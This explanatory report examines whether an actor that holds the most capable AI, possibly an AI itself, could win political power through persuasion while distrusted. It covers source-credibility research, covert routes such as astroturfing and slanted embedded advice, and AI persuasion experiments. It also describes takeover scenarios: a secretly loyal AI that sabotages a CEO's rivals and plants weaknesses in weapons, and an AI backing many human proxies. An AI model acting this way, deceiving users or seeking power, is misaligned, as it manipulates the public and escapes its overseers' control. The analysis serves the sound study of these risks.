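# How AI persuasion could influence politics without a trusted source

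## What trust in a source does in persuasion

Persuasion is influence that works through a person's own thinking and that the person can, at least in principle, resist. Political persuasion happens in speeches, advertisements, news reports and talk among friends, and AI systems now do it too by writing messages and holding conversations. Psychologists have asked since the 1940s how much the success of persuasion depends on who seems to be speaking.

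In this report, the *leading actor* is the company, government, person or AI system that holds the most capable AI and wants political influence. The public and officials may well distrust it. Some people argue that it could steer politics anyway, because its persuasion can reach people through others, without a name attached, under invented names, or inside tools they already use. To judge that argument, we need to know how much trust contributes to persuasion and what people are trusting when they trust a source.

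### Four things an audience can trust

A reader might come across the claim that a new tax on data centres would drive construction abroad and leave the region with fewer jobs. The same words could appear in a message from a friend, a post by an anonymous account, an AI assistant's reply to a question about local taxes, or a statement by an AI company that runs data centres.

A reader can trust or distrust four things. The first is the argument itself, which the reader can test by, for instance, checking whether builders really do move when taxes rise. The second is the *messenger*, the person, account or tool from which the reader receives the message. The third is the tool or channel that carries the message, such as a messaging app, a social network or an assistant. The fourth is the *principal*, the party on whose behalf someone sends the message or slants the advice, whether or not the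 reader knows it.

In the company's statement, the messenger and the principal are the same, and everyone can see who gains. Many readers will discount the argument for that reason, perhaps unfairly, since self-interested arguments can be right. A reader may trust the friend's message because they have known the friend for years. But if the friend copied it from a text that the company wrote, the company is the principal, and the friend's honesty is no evidence of the company's. A reader of the anonymous account has little to judge it by except the argument and a general opinion of the social network. The assistant is both messenger and tool, and a person may trust it about taxes because it has been reliable about recipes and spreadsheets. That record is poor evidence of whether its maker has slanted the answers where the maker has money at stake.

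People can distrust an AI company and still believe what it wants them to believe, because their distrust protects them only if they know that the AI is persuading them on the company's behalf.

### The Yale experiment

*Source credibility* is how expert and how trustworthy an audience takes a messenger to be. According to a Macmillan psychology textbook, a credible source needs both qualities, so neither an expert tax lobbyist whom people distrust nor a trusted friend who lacks expertise would qualify. Credible people often also have better arguments, so researchers isolate the effect of credibility by keeping the text fixed and changing only the name on it. *Beyond Framing*, a paper on persuasion in global politics, calls any remaining difference a source cue effect, meaning an effect of the source's identity beyond that of the argument's content.

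Hovland and Weiss (1951), in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, ran the classic test on a history class at Yale. Students read a booklet of four short articles, on antihistamine drugs, atomic submarines, a steel shortage and the future of cinemas. The experimenters named a source at the end of each article and varied the names between booklets. They attributed the same submarine article to the physicist Robert Oppenheimer in some booklets and to *Pravda*, the Soviet newspaper, in others. In what looked like an unrelated national survey five days earlier, 94% of the class had rated Oppenheimer trustworthy, compared with 1% for *Pravda*.

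On balance, far more students moved towards an article's position when it was attributed to a trusted source. Hovland and Weiss counted the cases in which a student moved towards the article's position and subtracted those in which a student moved away. The net figure was 23.0% for high-credibility sources and 6.6% for low-credibility ones. The effect varied by topic, even within one classroom. On submarines, the net figures were 36% and zero, but on cinemas a film-gossip columnist did slightly better than *Fortune* magazine.

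The students learned the facts equally well from both kinds of source, scoring about 3.4 and 3.3 out of 4 on a quiz. Distrust stopped them from agreeing with what they read, but not from reading or understanding it. The paper describes the student's attitude as "I know what he is saying, but I don't believe it".

Four weeks later the students answered the same questions again, without warning. Agreement with the trusted sources had dropped by 10.7 percentage points and agreement with the distrusted ones had risen by 7.4. This left net changes of about 12% for the trusted sources and 14% for the distrusted ones, so the trusted sources no longer had an advantage. Hovland and two colleagues had seen something similar in wartime research on army films, where some opinion changes were larger after nine weeks than after five days. They had named it the *sleeper effect*.

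Hovland and Weiss proposed that people later recall what was said without thinking of who said it. Forgetting the source entirely does not quite fit as an explanation, since 55% of the students who had begun by disagreeing with a distrusted source could still name it after four weeks. Hovland and Weiss added that the effect should fail where a source is so closely tied to its position that thinking of the issue brings the source to mind. An AI company arguing against a tax on data centres looks close to that case.

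This was a small study. Only 61 students attended all three sessions, and each of the net figures rests on 122 readings.

### What half a century of repetitions found

*The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion* (Kumkale and Albarracín, 2004) pooled 72 data sets from 24 reports. It compared messages from a credible source, messages with no source information, and messages that came with a reason to discount them. That reason was usually a distrusted source, but in nearly a third of the data sets it was something else, most often a note that the message was false. The paper reports effects in standard deviations, which measure how widely answers spread within a group. The second measurement came on average about two and a half weeks after the message.

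| Comparison | At once | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Credible source against discredited message | 0.45 | 0.24 |
| Credible source against no source information | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| Discredited message against no source information | −0.31 | −0.02 |
| Discredited message against no message at all | 0.19 | 0.30 |

The rows do not add up exactly because they draw on different sets of experiments. The first row partly confirms the Yale result, since the gap halves but does not close. Most of the narrowing comes from a 0.21 fall in agreement among people who read credible messages. Agreement rose by only 0.08 among people who read discredited messages, and by the same amount among people who had read nothing. Kumkale and Albarracín therefore report a *relative* sleeper effect, in which distrusted messages hold up better over time than trusted ones. On average, they report no *absolute* sleeper effect,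 in which distrusted messages would become more persuasive because of what people had read.

An absolute effect did appear when the reason for doubt came after the message and readers were able and willing to think about the message, because they saw it more than once, knew the subject well or had a stake in it. The later gain was then about 0.25, presumably because these readers had already absorbed the arguments when they learned to doubt them. The gain also depended on the reason for doubt. It was 0.22 when a note declared the message false, but only 0.02, which is indistinguishable from zero, when the source was distrusted. A leading actor that signs its own messages therefore has little reason to expect them to become more persuasive over time.

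The middle rows of the table are more useful to a distrusted actor. Hovland and Weiss could not tell whether trusted names had helped or distrusted names had hurt, because every article in their booklets carried a name. In the pooled experiments, nearly all of the difference came from distrust hurting the message. A credible source did barely better than no source information, and a discredited message did clearly worse. If that holds generally, a distrusted actor can recover most of the persuasive effect it loses by leaving its name off.

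Kumkale and Albarracín presume, however, that readers thought the unattributed texts came from a credible source. Nearly nine in ten of the data sets used university students, and almost all the experiments took place in a laboratory or classroom, where a researcher gave participants the texts. A post from an unknown account has no such setting to make it seem credible.

### Receiving and accepting

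All of these participants read the message because someone asked them to, but outside the laboratory most political messages go unread. Zaller (1991), in *Information, Values, and Opinion*, describes opinion change in two steps. A person first *receives* a message, by being exposed to it and understanding it, and then *accepts* or rejects it.

The political scientist John Zaller built this into a well-known model in a 1992 book, and Magazinnik quotes its axioms in the lecture slides *Introduction to the American Political Process*. The more a person engages with an issue, the more messages about it they receive. People resist arguments that clash with their existing leanings, but only to the extent that they have the "contextual information" to notice the clash. Engaged citizens therefore receive many messages and can reject those that conflict with their views, while inattentive citizens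 receive few and generally accept them.

Trust most directly affects the second step, acceptance. Hovland and Weiss in effect held reception constant, and the difference in credibility affected only acceptance. A source's name is also contextual information in Zaller's sense. A reader who dislikes large technology companies but has never thought about data-centre taxes may need to see a company's name on an argument to realise that it conflicts with those leanings. Without the name, that reader is less able to resist the argument. A well-informed opponent of the industry will probably recognise the argument anyway.

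An unsigned message is at a disadvantage, though, because it cannot draw on people's trust in a political figure. *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out* (Zaller, 2012) restates the claim from Zaller's earlier book that many citizens, faced with a confusing number of issues, adopt the positions of the political figures they most trust. Zaller also concedes that the book neglected opinions that leaders cannot easily shape, such as hatred of taxes.

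Trust also affects whether people pay attention to a message at all, because they choose whom to read and which calls to answer. Hovland and Weiss warned that their results applied to a "captive audience". *Reach*, the share of the intended audience that receives a message and attends to it, costs money. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) tested chatbots built on Claude models of 2024 and early 2025 against campaign-style videos. Once people were paying attention, the two were about equally persuasive. Including the cost of getting that attention, the researchers estimated that chatbots cost $48 to $74 per persuaded voter and conventional campaigning cost $100, but conventional campaigning was much easier to scale up.

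In one of these experiments, the chatbot told some participants that it was human and others that it was an AI. This made no measurable difference to how much they changed their views. But the experiment did not test what would happen if participants learned that the chatbot was acting for a company with a stake in the matter.

### Persuasion, manipulation and deception

People who don't know who is behind a message may still be hearing good arguments, so cases of hidden influence can differ morally. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) defines terms that separate these cases. *Rational persuasion* works openly, through reason, evidence and sound argument. *Manipulation* works covertly, by exploiting vulnerabilities in how a person makes decisions. *Deception* is manipulation that works by giving the person false beliefs. People who were rationally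 persuaded can explain how and why they changed their minds and can stand by the change, while people who discover they were manipulated feel taken advantage of.

In the data-centre tax example, a company that publishes its cost figures under its own name is persuading rationally, if the figures are sound. An account that poses as a laid-off local electrician is deceiving readers, even if every figure in its post is correct, because they come away with a false belief about who is talking to them. An assistant that mentions the lost jobs but omits the tax revenue is harder to classify. Jones and Bergen acknowledge that there may be no clear line, and they give selective use of true facts as an example.

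Ordinary definitions of deception also require an intention to deceive, and philosophers disagree about whether AI systems have intentions. Jones and Bergen avoid this question by defining deception by its effects, so output that induces false beliefs counts whether or not the system intends it to. They reserve the term *strategic deception* for a system that can answer truthfully but gives misleading answers when its instructions or rewards favour doing so.

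Persuasion is *overt* if the audience can recognise it as an attempt to persuade, and *covert* if they cannot. Overt persuasion can still be deceptive, as in a signed advertisement full of falsehoods.

### How researchers measure the effect

In the usual experiment, researchers randomly assign people to see a message or not, ask both groups the same question, and compare the answers. They report the difference in one of several units, which are easy to confuse.

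Many studies ask for agreement on a scale from 0 to 100 and report the change in the average. Others report the change in the share of people who choose an answer, such as "yes, I support it". Writers call both changes percentage-point shifts, though they can differ a lot. Suppose a message moves every reader up by 10 points on the 0–100 scale. The average rises by 10, but the share of readers above 50 rises by the fraction who started between 40 and 50, which might be 3% or 30%.

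In the first chatbot experiment by Chen and colleagues, the chatbot raised support for benefits for undocumented immigrants by an average of 0.363 points on a five-point scale across three questions, equivalent to about 9 points on a 0–100 scale. On the one question about college tuition, the share in favour rose by about 13 percentage points. Five weeks later, the average increase had shrunk from 0.363 to 0.206 points.

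Kumkale and Albarracín combined studies that used different scales by expressing effects in standard deviations. Their immediate gap between credible and discredited messages was 0.45 standard deviations, or about 11 points on a 0–100 scale if the answers have a standard deviation of 25 points. Hovland and Weiss reported net percentages, which are based on how many people changed their opinions, regardless of how much.

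Some evaluations only ask people how persuasive a message seems. Chen and colleagues argue that these ratings rarely track how the message affects opinions, and they criticize OpenAI's risk assessment of its o1 model for relying mainly on such ratings.

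## The argument that a leading AI actor need not be trusted

If distrust works mainly by making people discount a source they recognise, an actor that few people trust might still persuade them by staying out of sight. The argument that a leading actor could gain political power in this way has five premises:

1. The actor persuades better than its rivals do.
2. People can accept a message without trusting its principal.
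3. The actor can reach the people who matter, whether they are voters, officials or the people who advise officials.
4. It stays hidden for long enough.
5. The opinions it changes become political power.

"Long enough" in premise 4 means until exposure would do the actor little harm, perhaps because its allies already hold office or because too many people depend on its AI. Meeting some of the premises can make others harder to meet. For example, an actor that sends more messages reaches more people but also leaves more evidence for investigators to find.

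There is good evidence for Premise 1 when the rivals are human. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with several groups of human persuaders in text conversations about UK policy. One group was 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who chose the topics and did about eight hours of paid research. On a 0–100 scale of agreement, the debaters moved people by 8.3 points, and the AI systems moved them by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

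In politics, though, a leading actor's rivals will also have AI. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reports large gains in persuasiveness from post-training, the further training that developers give a model after it has learned to predict text. Powerful actors with privileged access to these methods could therefore have a substantial advantage in shaping public opinion. It is unclear how much of that advantage would remain once rivals trained their own models to persuade.

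AI's advantage over humans also seems to depend on the format. The AI systems answered almost instantly with about 294 words, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited an AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. A two-sentence post, or a message a friend passes on, has little room for facts. An actor using such messages might still gain from producing them cheaply, but each one may be no more persuasive than a skilled human's.

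### Four routes around distrust

Each of the four routes puts something else in the place of trust in the principal.

A *human intermediary* is a person who passes on a principal's message in their own name, knowingly or not. The audience can then rely on the intermediary's standing instead of trusting the principal. If a popular mayor gives a speech against the data-centre tax, listeners judge the mayor, even if the AI company's system wrote every word. The company still has to win over the mayor by persuasion, payment or useful help.

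In an *undisclosed message*, the actor hides from the reader that an AI wrote it, that it is meant to persuade, or who its principal is. Nothing replaces trust here, but the reader has no visible principal to distrust. In the experiments that Kumkale and Albarracín pooled, messages without a source persuaded almost as well as messages from a credible one. *The Closing Window* (2026), on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, mentions one documented case in which an AI company apparently funded an AI-generated news site that focused on discrediting critics. The actor may also use *personalisation*, fitting the message to known facts about the recipient.

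*Astroturfing* is faking independent public support by inventing or impersonating citizens. It doesn't need a trusted source because people are influenced by how many supporters there appear to be. Someone who ignores one anonymous account may take notice of what looks like several hundred neighbours. A council member may respond to the apparent level of support without being persuaded by the argument.

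*Embedded advice* is advice, summaries or suggested wording from a tool people use for other purposes. People trust the tool because it has served them well on everyday tasks, so they don't need to trust the principal. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* goes further, arguing that it will usually be in a person's interest to believe the AI, so the difficulty is noticing when something is wrong.

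The routes can also combine. When the mayor asks an assistant to draft the speech and the assistant slants it, the mayor receives embedded advice and then, by giving the speech, becomes a human intermediary for it.

### How the idea developed

The argument grew out of a broader worry about how AI would affect public debate. An online essay from 2020 described "persuasion tools", some of which already existed in weak form. They included "feeders", which select the news that people see, and "coaches", which tell a user how to win over another person but don't talk to that person themselves. The essay anticipated slow progress and improving defences, and its main concern was that societies would become worse at noticing and solving their problems. If some ideologies had better tools than others, they would spread at the others' expense. This scenario did not centre on any single company or AI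 system.

Barnes's *Risks from AI persuasion* (2021) comes closer, because it starts from the problem of distrust. Our ancestors presumably gained from manipulating others and from resisting manipulation. Evolution should therefore have left few easy ways for an untrusted party to change people's important actions in a short interaction. The political evidence Barnes found was consistent with this. Only about 5% of Americans switched their party leaning between 2011 and 2017, and studies of propaganda found small effects, such as 1 or 2 percentage points of vote share.

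Friends and partners probably influence people far more than strangers do, but human persuaders have only so many hours for personal conversation, a limit AI systems do not have. Barnes describes a companion that forms an emotional bond with its user over some months, and then has about as much influence on the user's opinions as a charismatic and opinionated partner. Another possibility is an assistant that is reliably right about matters its user can check, so the user comes to rely on it for matters they cannot check and lets it filter their news. In both cases, people come to trust the companion or assistant rather than whoever controls its opinions.

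Barnes gave each of these a 30% chance of becoming technically possible, with about $100 million of dedicated effort, at least a year before AI capable of long-term strategic planning. Barnes gave a 15% chance to an AI that could win the trust of people who had been warned it might be lying. Barnes called these "very made-up numbers", and they are more useful as a ranking, in which winning trust slowly through usefulness or companionship looked easier than overcoming open distrust.

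The essay also describes an early version of the leading actor. In its pessimistic scenario, companies facing unwelcome regulation use their companion bots to turn the public against it, by making people feel sorry for a bot that "is afraid of getting modified or shut down". Barnes suspected that there was a "point of no return", after which the controllers of persuasive systems could co-opt any attempt to make AI truthful. "Long enough" in premise 4 could be read as long enough to reach that point.

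A commenter on the essay found companions and charismatic bots too exotic and proposed a more mundane scenario in which AI makes censorship a hundred times cheaper and propaganda twice as effective. If an hour a week of partisan content used to move someone 2 percentile points along the ideological spectrum, it would now move them 4. The commenter thought even this would be dangerous, because the ideologies with the newest tools would gain ground on the rest.

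Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) moved from public debate to how someone could seize a state. In its scenario, the danger comes from a few people having exclusive access to AI better than the best human experts at persuasion, strategy, hacking and weapons design. Leaders of an AI project might also be able to hide how capable their systems were, since in April 2025 no rule required companies to disclose the abilities of models they used only internally. An AI secretly loyal to one person could help that person fully, do worse work for everyone else, and give opponents misleading advice.

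In one of the report's illustrations, most officers in a country's armed forces rely on the same AI adviser. A small group hacks into it and has it tell all the officers at once that a coup has broad military support and has already succeeded. The plotters themselves need little trust, because even officers who dislike them or disagree with them only have to believe the adviser about what their colleagues are doing. Forethought notes that coups often succeed by making success look inevitable. Such a plot turns beliefs into power much faster than winning an election, but it also takes hacking and a group of willing officers.

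### A chief executive's rise

In October 2025, Alex Kastner, a contributor to the AI Futures Project, which publishes AI forecasts, wrote a scenario using several of these ideas. In it, the chief executive of a fictional company, OpenBrain, controls an AI, Agent-5, that is secretly loyal to him. Everyone else believes it follows the company's published rules.

The scenario rests on four assumptions:

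- AI alignment works in time, meaning that AI systems end up with the goals their developers intend.
- Checking which goals an AI has is harder than instilling them, so nobody discovers the plot.
- One company in one country has a commanding lead.
- The head of that company is hungry for power and takes the opportunity when it comes.

Kastner points out a tension between the first two, since developers who cannot check an AI's goals will struggle to know whether they have instilled the right ones. The scenario also uses the very fast AI progress of *AI 2027*, an earlier scenario from the same group, although Kastner expects the main dynamics to hold if progress is slower. The team's estimates of the chance that a chief executive uses AI to become dictator range from 2% to 20%, assuming that AI itself does not take over. Those estimates cover any method, including military ones.

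The political part begins in early 2028, when Agent-5 and its oversight committee, which it influences, lobby the US government to combine the country's AI computing power in one project, citing competition with China. The President agrees, and OpenBrain's American competitors lose the means to run rival systems.

Agent-5 then spreads through the economy and the government, and ambitious people everywhere ask it for help. It advises the chief executive on his appearance, writes his speeches and tells him what to post. It does the same for other people, but it helps him and his allies more effectively and subtly sabotages his rivals at pivotal moments. Agent-5 also runs or writes the algorithms of most social media sites, and it slightly promotes stories that flatter him and slightly demotes stories that do not. Many people come to see him as the most competent and visionary figure around.

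He becomes a special adviser, without running for office, after a politician with close ties to him wins the 2028 presidential election. He gradually replaces the other advisers with people loyal to him, until the President has little more than formal authority. Chinese diplomats reach agreements with him before Xi Jinping and the US President hold a ceremonial meeting. Agent-5 times the public's discovery of this to limit the outcry, and people regularly joke about his dominance before they come to accept it.

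The story relies mostly on embedded advice, through the feeds and the poor help that rivals receive, and on a human intermediary who wins the election. It has no invented citizens. The chief executive is a visible figure, but Agent-5 secretly works for him, and he gains power partly because it makes people admire him. The scenario is therefore as much about manufacturing trust in a principal as about gaining influence without trust, and a company that the public already disliked would start from a worse position.

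The chief executive's power also rests on more than opinion. By the end he controls the most powerful AI in the country, and Agent-5 has secretly put weaknesses in the military's autonomous weapons that he could exploit if needed. A reader might find the ending plausible mainly for those reasons.

Kastner adds that any would-be dictator faces a complication, because an AI that is loyal to the chief executive looks basically identical from the outside to one that is using him and will turn on him later. The leading actor in the story could be Agent-5 itself.

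### Human proxies

An AI system seeking power for itself would probably face even more distrust than a chief executive, and it could not stand for election. Some people who expect AI systems to seek power think such a system could avoid both problems by backing a human proxy or, more realistically, several.

The argument is that an AI should not need superhuman persuasion, because Napoleon, Lenin and Hitler gained enormous power with human abilities. Critics reply that such leaders always had to work with other powerful people and never fully took over. But twentieth-century dictators could order vast industrial and military projects, such as Stalin's atomic bomb, and that degree of control might be all an AI needs. Luck clearly mattered too, since Lenin failed for years until a war gave him an opening. An AI could also wait for a crisis, and it could support many ambitious people at once,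 dropping those who failed and putting more effort into those making progress.

If each of 100 proxies in a portfolio independently had a 1% chance of taking power, there would be about a 63% chance that at least one succeeded. If each had a 0.1% chance, the chance of at least one success would be just under 10%.

Real proxies would not be independent, however. They would compete for the same few positions, and if they all used the same AI in the same way, exposing one could lead investigators to the others. The historical cases are also all successes, while most people with such ambitions fail, so we cannot infer from Lenin's success how many proxies an AI would have to back. A proxy who reached office might have little reason to stay loyal unless the AI still had something to offer.

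*Persuasion as Market Making* (Binder, 2026) explains why a proxy might cooperate with a patron they distrust, using the example of Lyndon Johnson's rise in the US Senate in the 1950s. The post of Democratic leader had almost no formal authority, and the previous two holders had lost their seats. Johnson treated all 203 committee seats as possible trades and persuaded senators to exchange their assignments for ones they valued more. He also learned who needed campaign money and who merely needed to be seen voting a certain way. Many senators disliked and distrusted Johnson but kept accepting his deals because they benefited from them.

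An AI with information about what many people wanted could find far more deals of this kind. Each person might gain from their own deal but still wish the AI did not become so powerful. Anyone who refused would lose the whole benefit and do almost nothing to stop everyone else from accepting.

This way of gaining power does not need premise 4, since Johnson's role was no secret. It does need a narrow kind of trust, because the senators could doubt Johnson's motives but had to believe he would deliver. An AI company with a poor reputation for honesty could still be known for keeping its bargains. Bargaining may suit it better with officials, who have things to trade, than with the general public.

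### Multiplying a small chance by ten

In the online discussion of Kastner's scenario, one critic guessed, with low confidence, that slightly biased media and slight sabotage of opponents could raise the chief executive's odds of becoming dictator at most tenfold. The critic thought the odds without a secretly loyal AI were so small that even a tenfold increase would leave success unlikely.

Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. A 1% chance means odds of 1 to 99. Ten times that is 10 to 99, which is a chance of 10 in 109, or 9.2%. The same calculation for other starting points gives:

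| Chance without the AI's nudges | Chance after a tenfold increase in the odds |
|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% |
| 1% | 9.2% |
| 10% | 52.6% |

The objection is therefore strong if the chief executive starts with a one in a thousand chance of becoming dictator, and weak if he starts with one in ten. We can also work backwards from the AI Futures Project's estimates. If nudges were his only help and could multiply his odds by at most ten, a final chance of 2% would require a starting chance of about 0.2%. A final chance of 20% would require about 2.4%, which is high for one particular person in an established democracy.

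Kastner replied that the chief executive, unlike a random person, starts with power and prestige, and might have risen some of the way unaided with luck and political skill. He is also well placed to take credit for the benefits that Agent-5 brings. The critic answered that if the chief executive had a 10% chance without a secretly loyal AI, that would be alarming enough, and the secret loyalty would be a distraction. This seems right, because the higher his chance without such an AI, the less of the danger comes from hidden persuasion.

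A lot also depends on whether the limit of ten applies to the whole campaign or to each contest within it. Suppose the chief executive has to win three contests in a row, say for public popularity, for an ally's election and for control of the President's staff, and has a 10% chance in each once he has won the one before. His chance of winning all three is 0.1%. If Agent-5 multiplies his odds by ten in each contest, each chance rises to 52.6% and the chance of winning all three rises to 14.6%, which multiplies his overall odds by about 170. The critic meant the limit to cover the whole campaign, so anyone who finds a tenfold gain plausible in every contest must reject that limit.

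The two sides also disagreed about how capable the AI would be. The critic at first took Agent-5 to be only somewhat better than humans at politics. After learning that *AI 2027* describes it as wildly superhuman, the critic put the chance that such manipulation would succeed above 50%. Kastner tentatively thinks a much less capable AI would be enough, one as good as the best human politicians, extremely well informed about what everyone wants and knows, and able to influence all of them in a coordinated way. A supporter of the scenario compared this to a war in which one robot would need extraordinary abilities to defeat an army, but a million robots might manage it with ordinary expertise.

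The comparison with an army is incomplete. Another participant in the discussion pointed out that there is research on nudging large categories of people, but saw no evidence that an AI could get particular individuals to do particular things. Several of the scenario's steps require specific actions from individuals, such as a President appointing one particular adviser and dismissing another. A shift of a few points in average opinion does not by itself make that happen.

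### The comparison with TikTok

The same critic compared Agent-5 to TikTok, which a few years ago could have adjusted what its many users saw in much the same way. The critic doubted that TikTok could ever have put a candidate much friendlier to the Chinese Communist Party into power, even one who started from a position as strong as the chief executive's. People losing power would notice a massive shift in the balance and suspect foul play. The actor would then have to manipulate the media fairly blatantly and run a giant cover-up, rather than rely on influence too subtle to notice.

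Such doubts have a precedent in the case of Cambridge Analytica. After the 2016 US election and British referendum on EU membership, many people believed that the data company had swayed both votes by tailoring messages to personal data. According to Transformer's *AI is persuasive, but that’s not the real problem for democracy*, later research has largely debunked claims about what such targeting could do.

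Neither case settles the matter. The critic was guessing what TikTok could have achieved, not describing a failed attempt, and Cambridge Analytica did not have AI that could hold a conversation. TikTok also controlled only a feed, and did not write politicians' speeches or advise their opponents. Kastner expects a superintelligent campaign to be far more potent than existing social media, because it could tailor its nudges to each person and coordinate them across the internet.

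The comparison is more damaging to the part of the scenario that relies on public opinion. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) predicts that even with widespread AI use, most people will still see relatively little political news, and that it will remain difficult to change public opinion durably at scale. If so, premise 3 is hard to satisfy for ordinary voters, which also weakens premise 5. An actor that concentrated on a few hundred officials and advisers would avoid much of this problem, although those people are more used to attempts to influence them.

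### Whether rivals would adapt

People who doubt the proxy argument sometimes compare politics to an efficient market. Many capable people already want power, so few easy ways of getting it remain unused. People also adapt to new tricks, whereas software with a security flaw stays vulnerable until someone repairs it. If one party began winning with AI-written messages, its opponents would copy the method, and voters would grow warier.

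Revolutions, the usual counterexample, show that adaptation sometimes comes too late, but not that an AI could rely on such delays. Political talents such as Lenin and Napoleon did outcompete their rivals for power, most often during a crisis, and advanced AI could itself cause crises through mass unemployment.

The coaching experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues gives some direct evidence on how well human persuaders can adapt. After losing to the AI, 43 of the elite debaters spent two four-hour sessions with a tool that let them practise against it, see its instructions, and read what it would have written at any point in their own past conversations. They then wrote 19% more words per message and made 54% more checkable claims per conversation. Yet they became only 1.0 point more persuasive on the 0–100 scale, a gain too small to distinguish from chance, and the AI still led by 4.1 points.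 Rivals who studied a leading actor's methods would probably still need comparable AI to be as persuasive. The experiment did not test whether audiences become harder to persuade as they get used to such conversations.

Rivals with good AI would be a much bigger obstacle. Forethought accepts that if everyone had the same capabilities, different actors could keep each other in check. Binder expects competing AI systems to offer people better deals, which would leave each system with less power. But he doubts that the competition would stay even, because a smarter system could use its early gains to get further ahead. In Kastner's scenario, OpenBrain leads its American rivals by only three to six months. The chief executive has the rivals' projects shut down before his political rise begins, partly because competing AIs would limit what Agent-5 could do without giving itself away.

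## Whether people must know or trust the speaker to be persuaded

Premise 1 is that the leading actor persuades better than its rivals, and premise 2 is that people can accept a message without trusting its principal. Researchers can test both by having people discuss politics with a stranger and varying who the stranger is or what people learn about the stranger.

Hackenburg and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on premise 1. They found that AI systems were more persuasive than elite debaters. In four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, persuaders held 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. Three experiments were about UK policy and the fourth was about giving to charity.

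### Strangers in a text chat

In the policy experiments, participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, and a web platform then randomly matched each of them with an AI or a human persuader. The conversation typically lasted six exchanges over 14 minutes, and participants then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political. The AI persuaders were models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, instructed to persuade people by giving them information.

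The researchers tried hard to find humans who could win. They used ordinary online workers as a baseline. They selected a stronger group through a three-week tournament, taking roughly the top tenth of 1,154 people who held 9,475 conversations. The canvassers worked for a UK fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. Everyone except the ordinary workers competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

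| Human persuaders | Number | Their shift on the 0–100 scale | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The shifts are relative to the control group. The lead in the last row comes from the second experiment alone, where the AI did slightly better than it did overall.

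There is little sign that even the best individual persuaders matched the AI. The most persuasive of the 275 people in the first two experiments shifted views by an estimated 9.9 points, 4.0 points less than the AI's average in those experiments. Among participants who began opposed to a policy, 48% ended up supporting it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human, depending on the group.

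Most of both effects had worn off when the researchers surveyed participants again five to ten months later. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero.

### What the participants knew

Hackenburg and colleagues did not tell participants whether their partner was a human or an AI. They also did not ask participants to guess, because most had several conversations and the question might have affected the later ones. The partner had no reputation and no history with the participant, so the persuasion cannot have come from trust in a familiar source.

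Many participants probably worked out that they were talking to an AI, since it replied almost instantly and at length. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, a 2025 paper about debates with an older model, people correctly identified an AI opponent about three times in four. The experiments therefore test persuasion by an unidentified partner, which differs slightly from persuasion by an AI that passes for human. Participants also could not know whether someone with a stake in the policy had chosen the arguments.

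### Why speed and length matter

When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points, with a margin of error of about 1.7 points.

These limits mainly reduced how much the AI could tell people. It made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 under the limits. Across the human and AI groups, each doubling of the number of claims went with roughly the same gain in persuasiveness, and this relationship accounted for 89% of the differences in persuasiveness between groups. Once the researchers adjusted for the number of claims, they found no clear difference between humans and AI. Participants rated the slower AI 7.5 points out of 100 more human-like but its arguments about 12 points weaker, so seeming more human evidently did not make up for making fewer claims.

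This would support premise 2 if the facts persuaded people regardless of who supplied them. However, accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, and the share of a partner's claims that were wrong had almost no relation to whether participants felt the partner had lied (a correlation of 0.05). Participants could not have checked 37 claims in 14 minutes, so if those claims changed their minds, they must have taken many of them on the speaker's word, which is a kind of trust even if they never thought about it.

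### Small donations

People can change a stated opinion without giving anything up, so the fourth experiment measured donations. Participants talked to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. They then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence. The AI persuaded somewhat more people to give, and those who gave also gave more.

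An earlier paper by several of the same researchers, *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), found that the conversations that changed opinions most were not the ones that changed behaviour most. Facts about the issue were among the best of eight strategies for changing opinions and the worst for changing behaviour. In the donation experiment, the AI therefore talked about what a donation would achieve.

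Linch (2026) argues in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* that the donation result is overstated, because people were giving away fractions of a pound and may behave differently with larger sums. This criticism seems fair, since the study supplied the money. Also, when the researchers offered participants another £1 about four and a half months later, they detected no effect from either the AI or the canvassers.

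Linch's best guess is that current AI is between the median person and the median professional at persuasion, broadly defined to include attracting attention and building relationships. Linch gives more weight to how little effect AI persuasion seems to have had in the world than to the experiments. The evidence for premise 1 is strong for long text conversations with people who have agreed to have them, and much weaker in other situations.

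### Learning that an AI wrote the message

People might be harder to persuade if they knew more about the speaker. The effect differs greatly depending on whether they learn that an AI wrote the message, that the message is meant to persuade them, or whom the AI serves.

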